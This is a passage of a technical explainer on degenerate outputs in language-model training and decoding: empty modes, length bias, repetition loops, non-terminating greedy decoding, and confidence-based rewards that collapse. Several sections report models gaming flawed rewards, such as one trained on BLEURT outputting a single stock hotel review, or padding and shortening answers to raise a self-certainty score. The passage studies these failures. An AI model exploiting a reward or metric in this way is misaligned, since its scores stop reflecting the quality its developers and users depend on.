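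These scores cover only the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower constrained searches finished. Those sentences were evidently easier, since unconstrained exact search scored 27.2 on them and 2.1 on the full set. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation does not fix the underlying modelling fault, because exact search still scored lower than ordinary beam search. The gap was only 0.6 BLEU, though, so length explains most of the lost BLEU on these sentences. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) supports this for Russian–English. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the score by more than 20 BLEU over the whole test set but by less than 2 on sentences of up to ten words, and a correction for length nearly removed the loss.

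One example shows what a model's most probable non-empty outputs look like when its most probable output overall is empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, took a headline about a bombing in Thailand and searched a Chinese–English model for the most probable translation at each of several lengths.

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
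| Any | (empty) | 7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | 9.22 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 9.77 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 10.37 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10.63 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 9.60 |

The twelve-token translation is more probable than any of the three before it, so a longer text can be more probable than a shorter one if it is more natural. It is still less than a fifth as probable as the empty translation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the best translations at a fixed length were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length was enough for a sentence, though they could only search up to twelve tokens.

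### How training reaches a mode that search misses

Beam search compares partial texts of equal length. An immediate ending with a probability of one in ten thousand is rarely among the ten best first tokens, so the search discards it before the probabilities of the longer translations have fallen below it. This is how the empty translation could be the mode for half the sentences without beam search ever returning it.

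Training on the LM loss removes this protection, because the output with the lowest loss is the scoring model's mode. The empty output may be far too rare to sample at the start, but training can move towards it gradually. Among a few sampled texts, the shorter ones usually have a lower loss, so policy gradient makes them more probable, including the end-of-sequence token where each one stopped. The next samples are then shorter on average, and this repeats until nearly empty outputs are common.

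In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this on recent models. Their reward was the log-probability that the original model gave to an answer, which is the LM loss with its sign reversed, with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 500 steps. In one variant, they left the end-of-sequence token out of the reward and fixed the response length so that stopping early would not raise the reward.

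| Reward | Response length | Best checkpoint, accuracy on Math500 | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the original model | Variable | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Log-probability under the original model | Fixed | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct final answer | Variable | 66.8% | 66.9% |

In the log-probability run with variable output length, accuracy held up at first and then collapsed. Fixing the length prevented most of the fall, even though the reward still favoured probable text. Mittal and colleagues attribute the instability to the tendency of high-likelihood samples to be short. The comparison is good evidence for that explanation because the two runs differ in how they treat length.

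### Model error or noisy data

Researchers disagree about why a model trained on full sentences gives so much probability to an empty one. Many attribute this to the model itself, and one possible cause is local normalisation, meaning that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at every step. To assign the right probability to ending at the first step, the network has to account for the total probability of everything that could follow each alternative, which is hard to learn.

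In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) provide evidence of model error. They removed all pairs with an empty source or translation from their training data, so a model that had learned the data perfectly would never output an empty translation. Their German–English model still gave empty translations a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and with a beam of 512 candidates, 52.5% of its outputs were empty.

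They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. Multiplying a probability by 0.9 raises its negative log by 0.105 nats. The measured negative log-probability of human translations rose by almost exactly that, from 0.40 to 0.51 nats per token, which takes the total for a twenty-word sentence from 8.0 to 10.2 nats. The total for the empty translation rose only from 8.94 to 9.41 nats, so smoothing is enough to make it more probable than the sentence.

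Shi and colleagues traced the rest to the end-of-sequence token. Training sentences of every length end with the same token, so the network gives that token some probability even at positions where no training sentence ended. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, the negative log-probability of an empty translation rose from 9.41 to 30.7 nats, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The outputs were still too short, at 74% of the reference length.

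Yoshida and colleagues argue that an empty mode doesn't require any model error. Suppose a prompt has $N$ equally likely good outputs, and a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains one of $K$ bad outputs instead. A perfectly fitted model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/K$. The mode is bad when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{K}{N+K}$$

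For a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad output to be the most probable one, or mode. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts and the same 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would have a bad mode, yet sampling from it would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws. Yoshida and colleagues call such examples low-entropy noise, because the bad outputs vary so little that each has a relatively large share of the probability. The empty output is an extreme case because there is only one.

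They adapted Stahlberg and Byrne's search to find exact modes for larger models:

| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters, trained on short stories | Story completion | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions) | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B trained for chat) | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

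LLaMA-7B was not trained to answer instructions, so its high rate of empty modes partly reflects an unfamiliar format. Alpaca and Guanaco learned from examples that always contained full answers, which probably explains their lower rates. Their remaining empty modes mostly came from open-ended prompts, while LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with one answer. This pattern fits the argument, because the probability is split among fewer good outputs when the question is factual.

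Some of the non-empty modes were no better than an empty output. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", and LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt. Translation models can have a similar problem. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams produced more output in the wrong language, some of it close to a copy of the source sentence. Each source has only one exact copy, so copying is also low-entropy noise if it occurs in the training data.

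The probability of an empty translation barely falls as the source sentence gets longer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports a drop from about 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, but the probability would have to fall exponentially to offset the growing number of valid translations. This result is consistent with both accounts, since the network might fail to learn a steep decline, or the data might contain a few empty translations at every length.

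Both accounts are probably right about some cases. Shi and colleagues had removed empty translations from their data, so that kind of noise can't explain their results. But even a perfect network would reproduce any empty or truncated texts in its data, and Yoshida and colleagues do not suggest that current models fit their data perfectly. A mode can also be unrepresentative without any noise or error. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence is close to an even mix.

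Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Digging Errors in NMT* that changes to training can nearly eliminate empty modes in English–German translation. Their standard model had an empty mode for 64.7% of sentences. The rate was 34.9% without label smoothing, and 0.9% after they added a model's translations of the training sentences to the data. Machine translations are usually less varied than human ones, so adding them may have worked by concentrating probability on fewer good outputs. Yan and colleagues suggest that it made the model more confident. They also warn against reading too much into a low rate of empty modes. Across their experiments, the models' rankings of their ten most probable translations matched quality about as well as a random ordering would.

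Whichever account is correct, the effect on a model trained on the LM loss is the same. The scoring model stays fixed during training, so if its mode is empty, the empty output has the lowest loss. Whether the cause is an error in the scoring model or noise in its data, it is now part of the loss, and better optimisation brings the trained model closer to the empty output.

### Sequence probability in newer models

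The total log-probability of a text still falls with its length in more recent models. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found a negative correlation between the two in outputs of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on every task. The correlation was close to −1 in one setting, with text-to-database queries sampled at a high temperature.

High probability is also an unreliable guide to quality. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. Within a dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, perhaps because models answer easy questions confidently. But among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks, all except a set of mathematics problems. Decoding settings that produced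 more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

The comparison within a prompt matters for training, because policy gradient with a per-prompt baseline reinforces some answers to a prompt over others. On most of these benchmarks, rewarding probability would therefore give little consistent push towards correct answers. Zenn and Geiping sampled outputs or used approximate search, so they do not report a rate of empty modes to compare with the 70.7% for LLaMA-7B.

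### How other losses score an empty text

An empty output scores well under the language-model loss because that loss has no term that penalises missing content. Losses that compare the output with a reference score it differently.

| Loss | Score of an empty output | Best possible score | When an empty output beats a non-empty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM loss | The cost of ending at once | The cost of the mode | Whenever the other text costs more in total |
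| Edit distance divided by reference length | 1 | 0 | Only if the other text is longer than the reference and matches little of it |
| Negative BLEU | 0 | −100 | Never |

Under edit distance, an output no longer than the reference can't score worse than the empty output's 1, because each wrong token needs one substitution in place of one insertion. Beyond the reference length, each surplus token adds a deletion. When the reference length is unknown, there is therefore a reason to stop early, but not to write nothing. This is consistent with Welleck and Cho's policy gradient run on edit distance, whose outputs were about half the human length instead of a few tokens. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) likewise reports that TER, a translation metric based on edit distance, favours shorter output.

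BLEU gives an empty output the worst possible score. It multiplies the average precision of the output's word strings, meaning the share of them that also occur in the reference, by a brevity penalty. For an output of length $c$ and a reference of length $r$, the penalty is

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Under BLEU's brevity penalty, an output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score, one a tenth as long keeps about 0.01%, and an empty one scores zero. Without the penalty, a system could get perfect precision by outputting a single word that is likely to appear in the reference.

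### Smoothed BLEU and short translations

Even a loss that rules out empty text can make outputs too short if its parts are out of balance. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) reports an example from older statistical translation systems. BLEU was designed for a whole test set. On a single sentence, it is zero whenever no four-word string matches, which makes it a poor guide for tuning. Many tuning methods therefore used BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matching strings and the total number of strings when computing each precision.

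The addition helps short outputs more. Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.67 when three of five words match, but only to 0.64 when six of ten match. An empty output gets a perfect smoothed precision of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1), and only the brevity penalty keeps its score at zero. BLEU+1 leaves that penalty unchanged, so an output that is a little too short loses relatively less of its score.

Nakov and colleagues ran two tuners, PRO and MIRA, with both versions of BLEU on Arabic–English data to find out whether the loss or the tuning method was responsible. The table gives output length divided by reference length on the tuning data. The last column swaps the previous column's tuning and test sets.

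| Tuner | Objective | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Sentence BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO | BLEU over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA | Sentence BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA | BLEU over many sentences | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

With either tuner, sentence BLEU+1 produced short translations while BLEU over many sentences produced translations of about the right length, so the objective was the main cause. PRO's outputs were somewhat shorter than MIRA's under the same objective, so the tuner probably contributed too. The shortfall was only 1% to 5%. The brevity penalty still applied, and tuning could only reweight the features of a system whose phrase tables were fixed.

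Nakov and colleagues removed most of the shortfall with a small change to the loss, adding one to the reference length in the brevity penalty to match the extra string in the precision. On the reversed IWSLT data, the length ratio rose from 0.952 to 0.991 and test BLEU improved by 0.65. *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation* (2017) later got comparable results with the original BLEU+1 by tuning on longer sentences, where adding one to each count changes the precision less.

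## Why can repetition or a stock sentence score well?

When edit distance is divided by the number of words in the reference, an empty output scores 1. This is poor, but a fluent sentence that guesses the reference wrongly can score just as badly. The table gives the scores of several outputs for the six-word reference "the cat sat on the mat".

| Output | Matching words | Changes needed | Edit distance |
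|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 6 insertions | 1.000 |
| a dog ran in a park | 0 | 6 substitutions | 1.000 |
| the | 1 | 5 insertions | 0.833 |
| the the | 2 | 4 insertions | 0.667 |
| the the the the the the | 2 | 4 substitutions | 0.667 |

A model that could predict the reference would get a loss of 0 by outputting it, so repeating a word would not help. No model can predict the reference for an open-ended prompt, which has many possible references. The model can only lower its average loss over them, and repeating a common word can do this because the word matches part of nearly every one.

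Repetition also helps when the position of a word is uncertain. Suppose the reference is equally likely to be "the cat sat on the mat" or "on the mat sat the cat". The output "the dog ran to the park" has "the" in the same two places as the first reference, so it scores 0.667 against that one but a worse 0.833 against the second, an average of 0.75. Six copies of "the" score 0.667 against both, since a copy lines up with "the" wherever it occurs. The model would do better still to write one of the two references and be right half the time, but when there are millions of reasonable continuations, an exact match is too unlikely to matter.

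Repeating "the" doesn't raise the word error rate until the output is longer than the reference, and it can lower the rate by matching more words. Against "the cat sat on the mat by the door", two copies give an error rate of 0.778 and six give 0.667. Against the six-word reference "the cat sat on the mat", adding a seventh copy raises the rate from 0.667 to 0.833.

This kind of hedging may help explain why the GPT-2 run with the lowest edit distance also produced the most repetitive text, although GPT-2 already repeated itself before this training. Hedging helps less in translation, because the source sentence determines much of the reference.

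### Averaging the cost per token

Dividing the LM loss by the number of tokens removes its preference for short text. As a training loss, however, an average has a different weakness, which is that a model can lower it by adding tokens that are nearly certain. If the first $m$ tokens cost $h_0$ nats each and all later ones cost $h_1$, the average over $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{m\,h_0 + (n-m)\,h_1}{n}$$

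which approaches $h_1$ as the text gets longer. In the table below, a ten-token sentence costs 2 nats per token the first time and 0.5 nats per token in every later copy. Ending at once costs 9 nats, and the other rows leave out the cost of ending.

| Output | Tokens | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Varied text at 3 nats per token | 100 | 300 | 3.00 |
| The sentence, 10 times | 100 | 65 | 0.65 |
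| The sentence, 50 times | 500 | 265 | 0.53 |

The empty output has the lowest total loss but the highest average loss. The loop has the lowest average loss, and each further copy lowers it slightly, so minimising the average favours continuing the loop over stopping.

The example assumes that the model assigns high probability to repeated text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, gave it inputs in which one sentence appeared over and over, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than in the first copy, even in the random strings. The average probability then rose almost steadily with further copies until it levelled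 off. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which makes a model's own greedy output especially prone to loops.

Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. They suggest that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier, but they leave the deeper cause open. The effect is a flaw in what the model learned. Only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, so a model that had learned this data perfectly would give a repeated sentence a very low probability.

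The flaw is most visible under greedy decoding, where the model's repetition rate was 44.2%, compared with 1.4% under nucleus sampling and 1.1% in human text. Xu and colleagues reduced the greedy rate to 22.0% by training the model further on artificially repeated text, with a loss that pushes each token's probability towards half its value in the previous copy. They mixed this equally with likelihood training, and perplexity fell from 25.7 to 24.3.

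*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested both the summed and the average log-probability as rewards on mathematics problems, using GRPO. The log-probabilities came from the model being trained, not from a fixed copy. With the sum, the outputs of Qwen2.5-3B quickly became short and its accuracy dropped sharply. With the average, the outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B grew longer and longer and training became unstable. Both results are in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but the comparison is not clean, because the two runs used different models and the smaller one often wrote repetitive text before training.

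### Optimising one translation metric at a time

A third reason a stock sentence can score well is that the metric gives it a high score whatever the reference is. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* reports several cases. The researchers trained six small translation models by likelihood, one for each direction between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They then continued training with MRT on one metric at a time, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

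Unlike BLEU, BERTScore compares words using a pretrained network's representations. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings, and the researchers used the last both with and without the source sentence. BARTScore uses the log-probabilities of a pretrained text generator. For translation into English, it scores the output and the reference against each other. For other directions, it scores the output given the source.

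Most runs went normally, but those trained on BARTScore and BLEURT did not. The table shows the percentage change in three scores after training on each of these two metrics. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Direction | BARTScore run: BARTScore | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT run: BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +92 | −100 | −574 | +15 | −100 | −435 |
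| German–English | +39 | −100 | −548 | +0.4 | −1 | +3 |
| English–Chinese | +89 | −100 | −496 | +29 | −97 | −349 |
| Chinese–English | +37 | −98 | −621 | +2 | −7 | +12 |
| English–Finnish | +83 | −100 | −265 | +2 | −51 | −8 |
| Finnish–English | +1 | −8 | −3 | +0.3 | −4 | +1 |

Training on BARTScore destroyed the translations in five of the six translation directions. Training on BLEURT destroyed the English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations and halved BLEU for English-to-Finnish, but changed little in the three directions into English.

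The runs that collapsed were also the longest. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps for English–German and 3,500 for English–Chinese, but after 1,400 or fewer in the other directions. BARTScore peaked after 550 steps for Finnish–English and after at least 1,050 elsewhere. In the directions with milder results, the metric may therefore still have a degenerate optimum that training failed to find.

After training on BLEURT, the English–German model answered 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. It answered another 386 with a version that differs by one capital letter. Together, these make up 36% of the test set. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored between 0.83 and 0.90 against the references "123", "a" and "May the sunshine always be with you". The fault is in the metric, since the review would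 get these scores whatever method had produced it.

The German–English model trained on BARTScore produced loops of "Mallorca! Mallorca!". Its two most frequent outputs were loops of different lengths, which appeared 141 and 137 times.

The researchers offer a different explanation for each metric. The English–German training data contains many hotel reviews, which makes such sentences easy for the translation model to produce. BLEURT was trained partly on translation corpora, with many synthetic examples added, and the researchers suggest this made it lenient towards the same sentences. They did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

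The researchers trace BARTScore's weakness to its use of generation probabilities, which tend to be high for text that is easy to generate. Self-reinforcing repetition fits this explanation, at least for the part of the score that measures how probable the output is. The other part, which measures how probable the reference is given the output, can also fail. When the researchers trained on that part alone, they found suffixes that a model could attach to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

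### Which metrics held up, and two repairs

BLEU and BERTScore were stable, partly because there was little left to gain. The translation models had been selected for BLEU, and neither metric improved for more than 300 steps. Training on COMET generally raised UniTE scores, and vice versa, but BLEU fell by 3% to 15% under COMET and by 6% to 39% under UniTE. The researchers think these models were learning to express the reference's meaning in different words, and they judge COMET and UniTE more robust. But the two metrics use the same pretrained network, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of robustness. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* acknowledges that the method cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

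The researchers tested two repairs on the English–German BLEURT run. The first mixed in the likelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$$

As likelihood made up more of the training objective, the damage to the other metrics disappeared. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the metrics trained on human ratings improved. Stopping the pure MRT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

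The second repair combined BLEURT with another metric and used no likelihood term. Adding BERTScore kept scores on the word-based metrics nearly stable and improved the COMET and UniTE scores. Adding COMET instead raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Both combinations removed the stock sentences. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. Entropy was 6.58 after training on BLEURT alone, roughly what 96 equally frequent sentences would give. With either combination it was 11.55, the same as for the human references and the maximum for a test set of this size.

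The researchers had reasoned that BLEURT needed to be combined with a metric that compares individual words, as BERTScore does. But combining it with COMET, which scores whole sentences, also worked, which suggests that the second metric only needs to have different weaknesses. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but terribly on COMET, so it no longer gets the best score when the two are combined.

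### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Since 2025, several groups have tried to improve reasoning models without human answers or unit tests by rewarding them for confidence in their own output. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that the usefulness of such a reward depends on a statistical link between confidence and correctness.

One version of the reward is simply the probability of the whole output. Three others average over its $T$ tokens. With $p_t$ as the model's distribution over the next token $y_t$ and $U$ as the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, they are

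$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average log-probability} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p_t(y_t) \\
\text{negative entropy} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v) \\
\text{self-certainty} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Negative entropy is highest when one token has nearly all the probability. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mainly on how little probability the model assigns to unlikely tokens.

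He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared these four rewards and a fifth, majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the most common one among several samples. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuned the settings for each reward separately. The probability reward made answers too short. Average log-probability and negative entropy led to repetitive padding, which raises an average as described above. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

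All the rewards had the same basic limitation: they strengthened what the model already preferred. He et al. trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the greedy answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. On the full dataset, training with a majority-vote reward at first worked as well as training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

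### Short outputs from an averaged reward

Averaging a reward over tokens does not always favour loops, and can make outputs shorter. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in the main experiment of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 programming problems with no KL penalty. As rewards, they tested self-certainty, negative entropy, average log-probability and probability disparity, which is the average gap in probability between the two most probable tokens.

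By step 100, all four rewards had cut the average output from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Training on unit tests with the same method left the average at about 5,300, so the four rewards caused most of the drop. Repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, but only to 0.002 with unit tests. Jin and colleagues call this repetition severe, but it is a small share of the text, and the drop in length was the larger change.

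A model can raise a per-token average by adding tokens that are nearly certain or by leaving out uncertain ones, such as the steps of a long argument. Its initial output length may affect which is easier. This model's outputs were already close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, so it had little room to add tokens but could cut many.

In a further set of runs, Jin and colleagues varied the number of outputs sampled per problem, and the same rewards ended at both extremes:

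| Reward | Final length, 16 samples | 12 samples | 8 samples | Final accuracy, 16 samples | 12 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | under 650 | about 3,000–3,200 | about 3,000–3,200 | 9.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Negative entropy | about 8,100 | under 1,400 | under 1,400 | 13.9% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Average log-probability | about 8,000 | 1,080 | 1,340 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
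| Probability disparity | about 8,180 | 950 | 1,380 | 13.3% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| Unit tests | 5,300–5,800 | 5,300–5,800 | 5,300–5,800 | 15.4% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

With 16 samples, outputs grew almost to the length limit under three of the rewards. Accuracy stayed near 14%, so some of these outputs must still have contained a working program. Jin and colleagues suggest that whether outputs grow or shrink depends on the strength of the gradient signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because their main runs also used 16 samples and the outputs became short under the same rewards. The self-certainty runs lasted 200 steps with 16 samples and 70 to 80 steps with fewer, so their output lengths are not directly comparable.

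Training on negative entropy improved accuracy at first, reaching 16.6% at about step 30, compared with the 15.4% that training on unit tests had reached by step 100. But the later damage was hard to undo. When Jin and colleagues switched a self-certainty model to unit tests at step 50, it reached 15.1% within 40 steps, but it reached only 12.0% when they switched at step 105. Larger models also wrote less as training went on, although the fall was less uniform for Qwen3-4B.

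### What those who report gains reply

Zhao and colleagues had reported considerable success with self-certainty a year earlier. Their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with their method but was 8.5% after training on correct mathematics answers. *No Free Lunch*, another study from 2025, found that confidence rewards could match or beat rewards based on checked answers early in training, but did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

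Zhao and colleagues recognised the risk of collapse and respond, in part, that the choice of confidence measure matters. When they rewarded low entropy instead of self-certainty, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B reached a similar peak under both rewards. It stayed near that peak with self-certainty, but with low entropy it declined and its answers grew longer.

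They also argue that the scorer has to change along with the model. When a fixed copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its outputs suddenly became longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training scored its own outputs. Using self-certainty directly as a differentiable loss, without policy gradient, also led to collapse.

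A KL penalty made little difference on mathematics, but on programming a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 raised LiveCodeBench accuracy from 8.1% to 15.3%. Larger models needed further changes. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem fixed this, and the method then reached 75.0% on MATH500, matching training on correct answers.

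Later results support only part of this defence. Jin and colleagues also computed their self-certainty reward from the current model, and outputs still shrank to about 600 tokens. Adding a KL penalty with the same coefficient of 0.005 slowed the decline, but by step 80 outputs had shrunk to about 1,460 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 15.0% to 13.0%. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, who worked on the original method, also co-wrote this less favourable study. On mathematics, He and colleagues found that a KL penalty prevented collapse for self-certainty but not for the other rewards.

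Differences in training length probably explain some of the disagreement. One pass through Zhao and colleagues' 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates, and Jin and colleagues' self-certainty run peaked at around step 50 and then declined. These counts are only roughly comparable because the learning rates and batch sizes differed.

Whether the model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. He et al. trained with majority voting for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes. The model never collapsed when trained on 32 or 128 problems but always did on 512 or more. With 32 problems, it improved on other benchmarks even when almost all the majority answers it trained on were wrong. The 32-problem run also stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps, about half that of the 512-problem run.

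## Why do some models never stop?

A model can fail to end its outputs even before it is trained on a task loss. After likelihood training on Wikipedia, GPT-2 ran to the length limit in more than a third of its greedy outputs, although every text it was trained on ended. So when a model trained on a task loss never stops, the task loss may not be the cause.

Welleck and colleagues (2020) call a model consistent if the total probability of all infinitely long outputs is zero. They show that a consistent model can still produce endless text, because most decoding algorithms do not follow the model's probabilities exactly.

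### Why full sampling ends

At each step, the network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It combines the hidden state with a vector for each token to get that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If there is an upper limit on the size of the hidden state, there are limits on the scores too, so the end-of-sequence token always keeps a probability of at least some fixed $\xi > 0$. Under ancestral sampling, the chance that an output is still going after $t$ tokens is then

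$$P(|Y| > t) \le (1-\xi)^t$$

which approaches zero as $t$ grows. With $\xi = 0.001$, fewer than 1% of outputs pass 5,000 tokens. The guarantee is weak when $\xi$ is tiny. If the end token had a probability of one in a million at every step, half of the outputs would pass 690,000 tokens, although all of them would end eventually.

The fixed minimum matters because a probability of ending that is merely above zero at every step does not guarantee that the output ends. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) construct a small recurrent network, which updates a hidden state token by token. The hidden state grows without limit, and the probability of ending starts at one half and falls as $1/(e^t+1)$. About 70% of the network's sampled outputs end, and the other 30% never do. If the probability fell more slowly, as $1/(t+1)$,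 every output would end with probability 1, because those probabilities add up to infinity while the network's have a finite sum.

Du and colleagues also proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers ends its output with probability 1 under ancestral sampling. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region, and each layer maps this region into another bounded one, however long the text is. The proof covers GPT-2, so its endless greedy outputs must come from how greedy decoding uses its probabilities.

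### How decoding can exclude the end token

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.5, token B 0.4 and the end token 0.1 at every step. Under ancestral sampling, an output has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 tokens. Greedy decoding always picks A, while top-k sampling with $k=2$ and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 draw only from A and B. These three methods never stop because they exclude the end token at every step.

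Welleck and colleagues call a decoding algorithm incomplete if it excludes at least one token at every step, as greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling usually do. To prove that such an algorithm can run forever, they build a recurrent network with a bounded hidden state, which makes the model consistent. They choose the token vectors so that every ordinary token has a positive score at every step and the end token has a negative one. The end token therefore always ranks last, and an algorithm that excludes even just the lowest-ranked token produces an infinite text with probability 1.

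The proof shows only that such a network exists. To find out how often trained networks behave like this, Welleck and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM to maximise the likelihood of sentences from Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra machinery for remembering earlier text. The table gives the percentage of outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence, averaged over ten training runs. The last two columns are for a modified sampler that always allows the end token.

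| Decoding | Simple network | LSTM | Simple network, end token always allowed | LSTM, end token always allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 | – | – |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 1.38 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 0.25 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
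| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Non-termination falls when the algorithm considers more tokens, as the theory predicts. It is a serious problem only for greedy decoding, and even there the rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for the simple network.

### Loops and imperfect learning

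The decoder produces endless text only if it excludes the end token at every step. Loops make this much more likely. When the model repeats a sentence, the context is nearly the same as before, so the model tends to rank the tokens in the same order. Repetition also makes the next copy more likely, a self-reinforcement effect that Xu and colleagues measured.

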